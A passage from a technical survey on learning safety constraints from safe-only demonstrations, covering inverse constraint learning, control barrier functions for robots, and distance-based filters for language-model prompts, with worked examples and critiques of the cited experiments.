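In the grid example, A, B and C are each one cell away from the first demonstration. With a threshold of d_r = 0.5 the learner would label all three unsafe, and with d_r = 1.5 it would label none unsafe. The second demonstration crosses A and B, which reduces their distance to zero, so a threshold of 0.5 then correctly labels only C unsafe. The distance rule can't separate states that are equally far from the data, so it needs demonstrations close to the true boundary.

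No safe demonstration can lie inside the unsafe region, so a gap of about d_r may remain between the demonstrations and the nearest labelled states. Peng and Billard reduce this gap by adding the state from each trajectory that is closest to those already labelled unsafe.

The reward filter in the second step discards policies that simply perform poorly. A half-trained robot may wander somewhere strange without gaining any reward by it, which is no evidence that the place is unsafe. If demonstrators may fall short of the best safe reward by a fraction δ, the filter keeps a trajectory when (1 − δ) times its reward is at least the demonstrator's reward. This formula works as intended only if rewards are positive. In two of the experiments the reward was minus the path length, and δ was 0.03 in one of them. Taken literally, the formula would then keep paths up to about 3% longer than the demonstration,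 although the filter was meant to keep only paths that were clearly shorter.

The memory of earlier labels in the last step solves a problem described in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the method. Suppose the policy cuts through the left side of an obstacle, and the classifier learns to label that side unsafe. The policy then moves to the right side, so the new data contain nothing from the left. After a few more rounds of training, the classifier may label the left side safe again.

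The earlier version had no distance threshold. It trained a classifier to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states, and assumed that every safe state had the same probability f of coming from a demonstration. It follows that

P(demonstrated | state) = f × P(safe | state)

With f = 0.4, a state that the classifier rates as 30% likely to be demonstrated is 75% likely to be safe, and the rating needed to call a state safe drops from 50% to 20%. But the assumption fails if the policy goes left around an obstacle where the demonstrators went right, even if both ways are safe. The later version dropped the assumption for that reason.

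### How well the distance rule works

Peng and Billard tested the later version in four simulated environments. In two of them, a robot hand had to reach a goal around hidden obstacles. The flat task had an obstacle made of two ellipses and used 4 demonstrations, while the three-dimensional task had tall cylinders and used 10. In both, the trained policies took almost no unsafe steps.

In the 3D experiments, the method achieved this by marking off a region about twice the size of the real obstacles. Averaged over 15 runs, the classifier identified 94.2% of the truly unsafe region, but only 47.6% of what it labeled unsafe was actually unsafe. The policy spent 0.47% of its steps in unsafe states, or about one step in 200. With a different way of controlling the hand, the classifier identified 99.9% of the unsafe region, its precision fell to 42.1%, and the policy spent 0.15% of its steps in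 unsafe states. A robot in an open space can stay well clear of obstacles, but one that has to reach between them may find no way through if the classifier also marks the gaps as unsafe.

In the third environment, the demonstrators kept to hidden speed limits that were stricter than the robot's own, especially in the vertical direction. With 30 demonstrations, 3.5% of the policy's steps broke a limit, compared with 28.1% for maximum-entropy constraint learning, an older method. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (their shared volume divided by their combined volume) was 0.87 for Peng and Billard's method and 0.77 for the older one. These scores look better than they are because about 73% of the speeds the robot can physically reach are unsafe. If the overlap covers all of those speeds, a classifier that rejected everything would score 0.73.

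The robot in the fourth environment was a two-legged cheetah with 18 measurements for its position and movement. Only one of them mattered to the hidden rule, which was not to go too far backwards. Of the four methods tested, Peng and Billard's had the best overlap and the second-lowest rate of unsafe steps.

The weak point is the threshold d_r, and Peng and Billard acknowledge that the results can depend strongly on it. A low value makes the estimate of the safe set more cautious, and at zero the learner rejects nearly everything that the demonstrators didn't visit. They used 0.12 for the flat reaching task, 0.03 for the 3D one and 0.01 for the speed limits. For the cheetah, they assumed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe and set the threshold to match. A user with only safe data would have to make a similar guess with no way to check it.

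### Why the simplest explanation can be too permissive

A learner can look for the constraints that would make the demonstrator's choices most likely, rather than for the trajectories the demonstrator rejected. Scobee and Sastry's method gives every safe trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and every unsafe trajectory a probability of zero.

Suppose the 4-move and 6-move routes are the only ones, and each move has a penalty of 1. If both routes are safe, the demonstrator takes the longer one with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 12%. If the shorter one is unsafe, the probability is 100%. One detour is weak evidence that the shorter route is unsafe, since it might be a lapse. But if the shorter route were safe, the probability that ten independent demonstrators would all take the longer one is less than one in a billion.

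Forbidding any route that nobody took makes the observed routes more likely, so maximizing likelihood alone would lead to the absurd conclusion that every other route is unsafe. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore aims to use as few unsafe states as possible, adding them one at a time and choosing whichever raises the likelihood most.

That preference makes the learner permissive. Forbidding A alone is enough to block the direct route, so the learner doesn't forbid B and C as well, even if all three are unsafe. If only C is unsafe, the first demonstration doesn't distinguish it from A or B. If the learner forbids the wrong one, it makes a false rejection and a false acceptance at once, and the robot may drive through C on a later task that starts at B. The hull, by contrast, leaves out everything that the examples don't prove safe.

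Demonstrations of several tasks help correct both kinds of error. People with different goals take different routes, so an excessive constraint soon conflicts with someone's safe trajectory, and new detours reveal unsafe cells that the first task didn't involve. All of Chou and colleagues' work relies on this, as does *DEMONSTRATE*. But the tasks must share the same constraint. For example, a robot arm may tilt an empty cup but not a full one. A learner that pools these two tasks would see tilting in a safe demonstration and conclude that it is always allowed.

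Inverse constrained reinforcement learning extends the likelihood approach to continuous problems by using a neural network to represent the constraint. The older method in Peng and Billard's comparison is of this type. Training pushes the network towards classifying every state the policy visits as unsafe and every demonstrated state as safe. When the policy starts to resemble the demonstrators, the same states are pushed in both directions. In the flat reaching task, the network ended up classifying some demonstrated states as unsafe, so these methods can be too strict as well as too permissive.

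*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* identifies another problem with multiplying a network's estimates of how likely each step is to be safe. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 37%, so the learner may reject a trajectory that contains no suspicious step. But it may accept a few steps with estimates near 50% if they bring enough reward.

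The paper's own algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each state separately and doesn't try to recover the constraint. A network estimates the probability φ that a state belongs among those the demonstrators visited. The agent then receives a mixture of the task reward r and a penalty:

φ × r + (1 − φ) × log φ

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state with φ = 0.9 is worth about 0.89, and an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth about −1.97. An agent that enters unfamiliar states can still earn reward by returning to familiar ones, so it can learn to recover. A trajectory-level judgement gives it no incentive to recover, because one bad step makes the whole trajectory count as bad.

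SafeQIL also compares each unfamiliar state with the most similar demonstrated state, and penalises the agent for expecting more total reward from the unfamiliar one. This makes it harder for a large reward to outweigh doubts about safety, but it also discourages the agent from using a safe shortcut that no demonstrator took. Because φ measures familiarity, SafeQIL still assumes that behaviour far from the data is unsafe.

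### When the demonstrator is wrong

People sometimes take needlessly long routes. If the 6-move detour was a mistake and the direct route is safe, the learner wrongly concludes that C is unsafe, even if it solved the integer program correctly.

Chou and colleagues allow for this with a tolerance. If a demonstration's cost can exceed that of the best safe trajectory by up to a fraction δ, the learner keeps as unsafe examples only trajectories whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In the grid example, it can keep the direct route if δ is below 50%. But if a demonstrator takes 102 moves where 100 would have been enough, the learner can keep the 100-move route only if δ is below 2%. A larger tolerance protects against false labels, but it discards the small detours that would show exactly where a boundary lies.

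In one of the 2018 experiments, people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. For a demonstration of cost c, Chou and colleagues treated any trajectory with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability steadily to zero between 0.9c and c. They therefore assigned a trajectory with a cost of 0.95c a 50% probability of being unsafe. This experiment had the largest error of any in the paper.

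False labels may also contradict the demonstrations or each other, so that no constraint fits all the data. The 2019 method then ignores as few of the generated trajectories as it can. This removes the contradictions, but not false labels that are consistent with the rest of the data.

On a grid, mislabelling a safe point as unsafe only makes the learner more cautious, but when the learner assumes a shape for the unsafe region, the same mistake can make it accept unsafe points. In the example of the field with a single forbidden stretch and safe crossings at 2 and 8 metres, suppose the forbidden stretch actually runs from 10 to 11 metres, and the demonstrator avoided crossing at 5 metres only because they didn't want muddy shoes. If the learner labels 5 metres as unsafe, it infers that the whole forbidden stretch lies between 2 and 8 metres, and wrongly certifies a crossing at 10.5 metres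 as safe.

Further safe demonstrations can expose some of these mistakes. If someone later crosses at 5 metres without breaking a rule, the label was false, and the learner can withdraw the label and everything inferred from it. But a demonstrator who dislikes mud will keep avoiding that spot, and each detour will look like more evidence that it is unsafe.

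## What do artificial unsafe points near the safe data add?

A learner can generate points around the safe data, label them all unsafe, and train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups. It can do this even when it doesn't know what the demonstrator wanted and so can't infer anything from a detour. Researchers were already using this method to detect network intrusions when Steinwart, Hush and Scovel worked out what such a classifier learns, in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005).

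The user draws the artificial points from a distribution of their own choice, called the reference distribution. Let q(x) be the density of safe behaviour at x, and μ(x) the density of the reference distribution. The user also picks a number ρ, and gives the safe examples a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial points a total weight of ρ/(1 + ρ). At any point x, the weighted share of safe examples is then

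q(x) / (q(x) + ρμ(x))

The best possible classifier accepts x if this share is above one half, which happens exactly when q(x)/μ(x) > ρ. The accepted region, where safe behaviour is more than ρ times as dense as the artificial points, is called a density level set. If the reference distribution is uniform, this is a minimum-volume set. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted support vector machine approaches this region as both samples grow.

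In the earlier example, nine in ten drivers are spread evenly over the 5-by-5 square and the rest over the other half of the triangle. If we spread the artificial points evenly over all combinations of x and y from 0 to 20, the ratio q/μ is 14.4 in the square, 1.6 in the rest of the triangle and zero everywhere else. With ρ = 1, the ideal classifier then accepts exactly the true triangle. If we spread the artificial points over a 10-by-10 square instead, the two ratios drop to 3.6 and 0.4, and the classifier accepts only the 5-by-5 square. Coverage by volume falls from 100% to 50%, although the drivers and our knowledge of the rule are unchanged.

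The learner labels every artificial point unsafe without observing whether it is. When the points cover the 20-by-20 square, one in eight of them lands inside the true safe set and is mislabeled. The theorem still holds, because the artificial points are used only to measure a region's size. But they give no information about where the true safe set ends. They reflect an assumption about where unsafe cases are likely to be, as do the synthetic outliers that researchers make for image classifiers and the perturbations they add to driving data.

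Steinwart and colleagues point out that if "anomalous" just means "rare compared with the reference distribution", the user's choice of μ and ρ defines the anomalies, so that choice can't be wrong. But if the aim is to catch a real class of cases, such as intrusions, the user has to guess μ and ρ from background knowledge, and the classifier may do very badly against intrusions even if it does very well against the artificial points. They also warn that other ways of sampling artificial points may lead to bad results.

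Their largest test used 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records with 12 features each. They trained on 4,000 records and 10,000 evenly spread artificial points. Their method and a mixture of Gaussian distributions did much better than the one-class support vector machine at nearly every value of ρ. However, the score counted only rejected records and accepted artificial points, so it measures how compactly a method encloses ordinary traffic and doesn't measure whether the method can detect intruders.

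### Where the artificial point lies

A single artificial point is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a learner knows that x and y can't be negative, and uses one straight line to separate the hull of the four demonstrations from the artificial point. A maximum-margin classifier chooses the line that stays as far as possible from both, which is the perpendicular bisector of the shortest segment between them.

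If the artificial point is at (7, 7), the closest point of the hull is (5, 5), so the line passes through (6, 6) and the learned limit is x + y ≤ 12. The learner accepts 72 units of area, 22 of which are unsafe. Moving the artificial point to (5.5, 5.5) lowers the limit to x + y ≤ 10.5, and only 5.1 of the 55.1 accepted units are unsafe.

Both points are unsafe, so their labels are correct. The hull alone contained no unsafe area, but the learner lost that guarantee when it added these points. The label at (7,7) shows only that the limit lies somewhere between (5,5) and (7,7). The classifier must place a boundary in that gap, and it places it in the middle.

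Extra safe data can make this worse. Without the driver at (5,5), the closest point of the hull to (5.5, 5.5) is (4,4), and the learned limit is x + y ≤ 9.5, which is conservative. Adding the driver back moves the learned limit to 10.5. The learned limit stays within the true limit only if the nearest demonstration falls short of the true limit by at least as much as the artificial point exceeds it. A user who doesn't know the true limit can't check this condition.

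A cautious learner could ignore the midpoint and use the correct label only for what follows from it. If the safe set is convex and (7,7) is unsafe, then (9,9) must be unsafe too, because (7,7) lies on the line between (9,9) and the safe point (5,5). But the hull already excludes (9,9). The learner also can't use the label to certify any new behaviour as safe. The limits 5x + 3y ≤ 40 and 3x + 5y ≤ 40 both remain possible because both exclude (7,7), and every point outside the hull violates at least one of them.

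Now suppose the artificial point is at (9,0), which is safe, and the learner labels it unsafe. The closest demonstration is (8,0), so the learned limit is x ≤ 8.5. This cuts off 1.1 units of safe area. It also leaves speeding unlimited, because one line can only bound the region on one side. If both quantities can reach 20 seconds, the learner accepts 170 units of area, about 121 of them unsafe.

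Surrounding the hull with artificial points supplies the missing side but doesn't solve the underlying problem. If the points lie one second from the hull in every direction, a flexible classifier will put its boundary about half a second outside the hull. This produces the same enlarged hull, which still includes unsafe policies. An engineer could have built it without artificial points.

### Control barrier functions

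Artificial points have a better-defined job in robotics, where they help a learner build a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state s that is zero or positive on a chosen safe region and negative outside it. At every state in the region, some available control must also satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α h(s)

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The value of h may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts inside the region and obeys the condition never leaves.

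For example, a slow robot might have to stay at least 1 metre from a wall, with its speed as the control input. If h is the distance to the wall minus 1 and α is 0.5 per second, the condition limits the robot's speed towards the wall to 2 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, 0.5 at 2 metres and zero at 1 metre. A planner can propose any speed, and a safety filter replaces it with the closest speed that meets the condition. For many robots, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve about a thousand times per second.

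Finding h is harder when the system can't stop at once. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 6 metres from the wall, it hasn't broken any rule yet, but no control input can prevent a crash. The barrier function has to exclude this state as well, for example by subtracting the braking distance from h.

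Safe demonstrations are useful because each one records a control that kept the system safe. If an expert continued safely from a state, failure wasn't inevitable from that state. Unlike a CMDP's cost limits, the barrier condition has to hold at every moment.

### Treating the rim of the data as unsafe

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn h from safe demonstrations and a model of how the system moves. Their method works like this:

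1. Record the states that the experts visited and the controls they used there.
2. Draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state. Call the region that these balls cover D.
3. Wrap a thin layer around D, sample artificial points throughout the layer, and label them all unsafe.
4. Find the function h with the smallest norm (roughly, the simplest one) that is at least γ_safe at the recorded states and at most −γ_unsafe at the artificial points, and that meets the barrier condition with some room to spare for each recorded control.

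The learner has checked h only at a finite number of points, so it needs a reason to trust h in between. That reason is smoothness. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h, which is the most that h can change per unit of distance, and suppose every point in the layer lies within a distance ε_N of an artificial point. If

ε_N < γ_unsafe / L

then h is negative throughout the layer, because it starts at −γ_unsafe or lower at the nearest artificial point and can't climb back to zero over so short a distance. With L = 1 and γ_unsafe = 0.05, the artificial points must leave no gap wider than 0.05 in any direction from a sample.

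*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to systems with imperfect models and sensors, and gives matching conditions for the safe side. If ε ≤ γ_safe / L, h stays at or above zero all around the recorded states. The barrier condition also needs dense data. If an expert's control meets it with a margin of 0.01, the same control still meets it at nearby states, but only until the margin reaches zero.

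These requirements conflict because h has to drop from γ_safe at the recorded states to −γ_unsafe in the layer, but it can't drop faster than L per unit of distance. If both margins are 0.05 and L is 1, the drop takes a distance of at least 0.1. The learner therefore stops requiring h to be positive at recorded states less than 0.1 from the artificial points, and the estimated safe set shrinks inwards from the edge of the data.

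If all the conditions hold, the boundary of the estimated safe set lies inside D, and the system can stay within that set forever. Much of the layer may be safe, so many of the artificial unsafe labels may be false. This reduces coverage but not safety. The point at (7,7) was correctly labelled, yet it made the learner accept unsafe policies. Safety depends on the layer touching the data on all sides, which keeps the boundary from moving outwards.

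The guarantee still depends on D being safe, which both papers assume. Robey and colleagues say this is easy to achieve by shrinking the balls or leaving out recorded states near the limit, which is true if someone knows where the limit is. In the driving example, the demonstration at (5,5) lies exactly on the limit, so a ball of any size around it contains unsafe policies. An engineer who didn't know the rule wouldn't know to leave that demonstration out.

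For many robots, though, the engineer knows the rule. Robey and colleagues use the example of two drones that must not collide, with demonstrations by people playing a video game. The minimum distance between the drones is easy to state, but it is hard to work out which combinations of position and speed allow them to keep it. The method is much better suited to that problem than to finding an unknown limit.

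### A lane-keeping test

Lindemann and colleagues tested their version on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. The car's state consisted of four numbers, including its speed, its distance from the intended path and its heading error. The expert was a conventional controller with access to all four.

In practice, Lindemann and colleagues relabelled part of the data as unsafe instead of sampling a layer outside it. For each recorded state, their algorithm counts how many other states have it among their 200 nearest neighbours. States near the edge of the data tend to have low counts. The researchers set the threshold so that 40% of the recorded states fell below it and were labelled "unsafe". A function that fits these labels perfectly therefore rejects 40% of the states that the expert visited, all of which were safe.

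Lindemann and colleagues also replaced the strict requirements on h with penalties for breaking them, because a neural network is much easier to train that way. The user then checks whether the trained network meets the conditions "satisfactorily", though they admit that it may not be possible to meet them all.

The trained controller drove the left turn it was trained on and then a new course, where one run ended in a collision. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies only where the data are dense enough and the network meets every condition. In another version, a network estimated the car's distance from the path using a dashboard camera, and the car strayed further from the path than the expert did. Some of this gap is due to the camera, because the expert still had the exact state.

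### Actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take

A layer around the data is hard to construct for camera images, because it isn't clear what moving slightly outwards from an image would mean. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, get their artificial points from actions instead. They train a network to imitate the demonstrators, so that it gives a probability density for each action in each state. At a demonstrated state, they pick random actions and keep those to which the network assigns low density. A model of the system's motion predicts the state that each of these actions would lead to after one time step, and the learner labels the predicted state unsafe.

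The method doesn't need a reward, and the demonstrators only have to stay safe and avoid states from which a crash is inevitable, even if the recording stops before the crash. The artificial points automatically lie close to the data. In the driving test, a car at 3.5 metres per second would move only about 18 centimetres in one 0.05-second time step.

Labeling rare actions as unsafe can be wrong, because an action may be rare for reasons other than danger. If a driver always keeps to the middle of a wide corridor, for example, a slight left turn is unlikely but harmless. The turn may even lead to a state that another demonstrator visited. The training data then contain the same state labeled both safe and unsafe, and the learner has to fit a compromise between the two labels.

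Castañeda and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In one, a round robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre room with a square obstacle in the middle, seen from above. The 5,000 training runs each consisted of two seconds of random actions, and the experimenters discarded every run that hit the obstacle or left the room. This is close to an ideal case for the method, since a demonstrator who acts at random doesn't favour any action, and an action is therefore rare mainly because it tends to lead to a discarded run.

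In the other task, a car drove around a square corridor, using its own camera for observations. The data were 450 five-second segments of a person driving, less than 40 minutes in all. Rare actions in these data could simply be ones the driver didn't like.

In the room, a controller that headed straight for the goal spent 46.7% of its time touching the obstacle or out of bounds without the filter, and 0.28% with it. In the corridor, a controller that only drove straight ahead spent 81% of its time against a wall. The filter reduced this to 1.56%, which is still about 0.8 seconds of contact in an average 50-second run.

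A simpler filter used the same imitation network to block unlikely actions, without a barrier function. At its strictest setting, it reduced contact to 2.5% in the room and 8.8% in the corridor. It also changed the controls much more than the barrier filter did, with a total squared change of 189 versus 109 in the room and 751 versus 278 in the corridor. The barrier function probably does better because it can let an unusual action pass when there is still room to recover. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the simpler filter chose from 200 random actions and, if none was acceptable, let the original command through, even if that meant driving into the wall.

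The method lacks the earlier guarantee. Castañeda and colleagues point out that training encourages the barrier condition only at separate points, and they don't check how h behaves between those points. They prefer the method partly because finding edge points by comparing every pair of states doesn't scale to large datasets. Their room data contained 500,000 states, so comparing every pair would require computing 250 billion distances.

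### Barriers from mixed records

Later work adds other sources of information about the boundary. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines barrier functions with inverse constraint learning, so it relies on the demonstrator's choices as well as on where the data lie. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) combines them with adversarial imitation learning, which trains a network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. The learner's own attempts provide the contrast to the safe data. "From observation" means that the demonstrations show states but not controls, so a learner can't test the barrier condition on the expert's controls as Robey and colleagues do.

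In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) use a fixed set of recordings that includes real collisions. They drove a small robot around pedestrians by hand for 40 minutes, and about 25 of those minutes came from runs that ended in failure. The collision itself is certainly unsafe, but a better driver might still have escaped in the moments just before it. The method therefore leaves the last nine steps before each collision, about 1.35 seconds, unlabeled.

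During training, the learner searches for a control that would take the robot from an unlabelled state to one that the current barrier function classifies as safe. The new state must also resemble the training data, because the barrier function is unreliable on unfamiliar states. If the learner finds such a control, it labels the original state safe. Otherwise it labels the state unsafe, which may be a mistake if a safe route exists but is missing from the data.

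In 30 real runs among moving pedestrians, the robot succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a standard method of learning a barrier function. The best conventional planner succeeded 86.7% of the time, only two fewer runs. The standard barrier method also had access to collision data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the real failures helped.

Yu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the standard method's attempt to make every recorded control satisfy the barrier condition, although the definition requires only one workable control per state. This distorts the barrier function when a person has driven sometimes boldly and sometimes timidly, and the robot drove in strange loops as a result. Castañeda and colleagues had deliberately applied the condition to every recorded control so that the filter would permit as many of the demonstrated actions as possible. That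 may be reasonable when the demonstrations are consistent, but it looks risky for recordings from many different drivers.

### Why the surroundings can't be filled in many dimensions

Robey and colleagues' guarantee requires artificial points throughout the layer, and their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the safe data fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the layer around it is 0.1 thick. Every location in the layer must be within 0.05 of an artificial point on every coordinate, so each artificial point covers a cube with sides of 0.1. In two dimensions, the layer requires 12² − 10² = 44 artificial points. In four dimensions it requires 10,736, and in ten it requires about 52 billion.

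A faster computer helps only with the artificial points. The demonstrations must also be dense, and covering the inside of the ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10 billion recorded states. At 20 states per second, recording them would take about 16 years of driving, even if the driver never repeated a state. Real demonstrations will cover a much smaller region, and the guarantee will hold only there.

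Scattering points at random over the whole space, as in the network traffic test, fails in a different way, because few points land near the safe data when there are many features. Suppose the safe data fill a box that spans half the range of each feature, and we count an artificial point as useful if it lands in a slightly larger box that spans 60%. In two dimensions, 36% of the points are useful. In ten dimensions the figure is 0.6%, and in a hundred it is less than one in 10²². The other points are so far from the data that almost any boundary separates the two. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues still holds with unlimited samples, but no one could generate enough. Yu and colleagues also reject sampling over the whole state space as impractical for high-dimensional systems.

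Generating the artificial points by taking one step with an unlikely action avoids most of this waste. A car with two controls can reach only a two-dimensional set of states in one step, however many numbers describe its state. The artificial points cover the directions in which the car can leave the data, and the learner doesn't need to know about the others.

Learned features reduce the dimension further. Each image in Castañeda and colleagues' tests had 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. For the robot in the room, a network compressed each image to three numbers, and the learner generated its artificial points in that three-dimensional space. A thousand samples at the spacing used above would fill a cube in that space.

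This makes barrier functions usable on camera images, and in BarrierSteer on the internal states of a language model, but safety then depends on what information the compression keeps. The network learned to reproduce images of the room as it was during training. If someone later puts a chair in the room, the network may turn the new image into the same three numbers as the empty room, and the filter will then let the robot drive into the chair. Adding artificial points in the three-dimensional space can't prevent this, because none of the three numbers records whether the chair is there.

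## Can a language model's safe region be learned without unsafe text?

Text has no obvious features to measure, such as seconds of tailgating, so a text filter takes its measurements from a neural network. One option is an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. Another option is to use the numbers inside the language model. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 entries. The hidden state at the last token can represent the whole text because it depends on all the tokens before it.

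Either way, each text becomes a point, and a learner can try to draw a region around the safe points. A convex hull won't work for most embeddings because filters commonly scale every embedding to length 1, which puts all the points on the surface of a sphere. As with the demonstrators on a circle, the hull then excludes any prompt whose embedding isn't identical to that of a safe example.

### Comparing prompts with their neighbours

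Trust The Typical, the filter by Ganguly and colleagues, uses distances instead. It starts from about 40,000 safe prompts and turns each into a point with three different encoders. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other new prompts in the same batch. It then measures four things:

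- whether the new prompt lies in any safe prompt's ball
- how many safe prompts' balls it lies in
- whether its own ball contains any safe prompt
- what share of the safe prompts its own ball contains

With three encoders, this gives twelve numbers per prompt. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussian distributions learns which combinations are normal for safe prompts, and the filter flags the rest.

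Ganguly and colleagues report that their filter, Trust The Typical, has false-alarm rates of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive social media posts. They define this rate as the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. DuoGuard, a filter trained on labelled examples, has rates of 75.2% and 61.7%. The Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, has lower rates than DuoGuard in the same results, 51.7% and 10.7%, so the paper is wrong to call DuoGuard the best baseline. Trust The Typical beats the Perspective API on five of the six toxicity benchmarks.

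The published rates probably measure the opposite error from the one in the stated definition. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and the reported rate was 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another test used 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and one of the reported rates was 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The rates therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that the filter accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, they are more useful than the stated definition suggests, because a user with only safe data can calibrate that threshold but cannot find the one that catches 95% of harmful prompts. Below, "error rate" means this share, and lower is better under either definition.

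### Does the filter detect harm or style?

The safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, which are mostly instructions to an assistant. The harmful prompts came from other datasets. A filter could do well on this test by detecting that a tweet isn't an instruction, whether or not the tweet is offensive. The test included no harmless tweets to reveal this mistake.

The results in other languages have the same problem. The support vector version scored almost identically on harmful prompts in 14 languages, from German to Japanese. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in every language. They may be right, but a filter that only recognised the benchmark would also score about the same in each language.

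OR-Bench is a better test because its safe and toxic prompts belong to one benchmark. Language models tend to refuse its safe prompts by mistake. After training on 3,500 of these safe prompts, Trust The Typical had an error rate of 25.2% with the support vector machine and 22.2% with the Gaussian mixture. Both rates are well below DuoGuard's 43.5%, but about ten times the rate on OffensEval. LlamaGuard, another filter trained on labels, did better at 14.8%.

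In a harder test, Ganguly and colleagues used hh-rlhf, a dataset of response pairs in which people chose the one they preferred. They treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did noticeably better than guessing. This isn't a fair test of harm detection, since a response can be rejected just for being less helpful, and many of the preferred responses contain profanity.

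The same dataset may have affected the main results. An appendix lists hh-rlhf as a fourth source of safe prompts, although the main text names only three. If a quarter of the "safe" prompts came from a dataset with that much toxic content, a filter trained on labelled examples could be marked wrong for correctly flagging toxic text. Trust The Typical would have an advantage because it was trained to accept such text.

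The filter's results on benchmarks whose harmful prompts read like ordinary questions also suggest that style matters. The scores here give the probability that a filter rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 50%. Depending on the version, the filter scored 61% or 73% on BeaverTails and 58% or 68% on XSTest, compared with 99% on OffensEval. DuoGuard reached 85% on BeaverTails.

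The best evidence against this explanation is the test with 46 harmful prompts rewritten as innocent-looking study questions, on which the filter scored 98%. But the safe prompts again came from a different source, and the harmful prompts may share a recognisable style because they were all rewritten by one method.

The choice of encoder also matters. When Ganguly and colleagues tried larger embedding models, the support vector version's error rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%. It still beat the other distance-based methods, but a user couldn't have predicted the increase from safe data alone.

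### A prompt's score depends on its batch

Two of the four measures use a ball whose size depends on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose a batch contains one harmful prompt and 99 safe ones, and k is 5. The ball around the harmful prompt extends to the fifth nearest of the 99 safe prompts. Because any safe prompt from the training data is like those 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 are ordered by distance from the harmful prompt. It lies inside the ball if it is among the nearest five, which has a probability of 5%.

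This calculation doesn't depend on the harmful prompt's content or its distance from the safe ones. A safe prompt in its place would also average 5%. Ganguly and colleagues use the same symmetry argument to calculate the expected value for safe prompts, but it applies to any single prompt that arrives among safe ones. On their own, these two measures therefore can't detect a lone harmful prompt.

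They work much better when harmful prompts arrive together. The nearest neighbours of an offensive tweet are then other offensive tweets, so its ball is small and contains few or no safe prompts. How often this happened in the tests depends on how the batches were mixed, which Ganguly and colleagues don't specify.

Without the two batch measures, the filter's error rate was between 21% and 35%, compared with less than 2% for the full version on the same datasets. The full version had higher error rates in the main tests, including 16.7% on RealToxicityPrompts, so the set-ups must have differed. If harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, the filter may perform more like the reduced version. In a speed test of live use, which checked partial responses in batches of 32, the filter added at most 6% to the running time, but the test didn't measure how much harmful text the filter caught.

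### A guarantee from in-domain text

A method trained only on acceptable text can offer a guarantee if it checks the response and not the prompt. Domain certification, a method from 2025, pairs the main model with a small guide model trained only on text from the intended domain, such as tax advice. In its simplest form, the system releases a response y to a prompt x only if

L(y | x) ≤ c · G(y)

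Here L is the main model's probability of writing y, G is the guide model's probability, and c is a constant. The system releases y only if the condition holds, and in that case the main model writes y with probability at most c · G(y). So no prompt can raise the probability that the system releases y in one attempt above c · G(y). For example, if the guide model gives a page of hate speech a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and c is 10³⁰, the limit is 10⁻³⁰.

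The limit applies to each response separately, and there are so many possible harmful responses that their combined probability could still be substantial. The guarantee also covers whether a response is in the domain, not whether it is safe, so ruinous tax advice would pass if it sounded like the training data.

### A polytope that needs labels

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) also uses a polytope, but learns it from text labelled safe or unsafe rather than from safe text alone. The paper treats writing as a CMDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. Its method, the Safety Polytope (SaP), is motivated by CoCoRL, which builds a conservative region from safe demonstrations.

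One reason for the change is computing time. For N points in d dimensions, Quickhull's running time grows like N to the power d/2. With 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 2,048, so 10,000 texts would take on the order of 10⁸¹⁹² steps. The hull would also reject nearly every new safe text.

SaP instead fixes the number of facets in advance and moves them by gradient descent. Let f be the features of a text, and let facet k require φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k. The training penalty for a safe text is

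Σ_k max(0, κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k)

and for an unsafe text it is

max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z)

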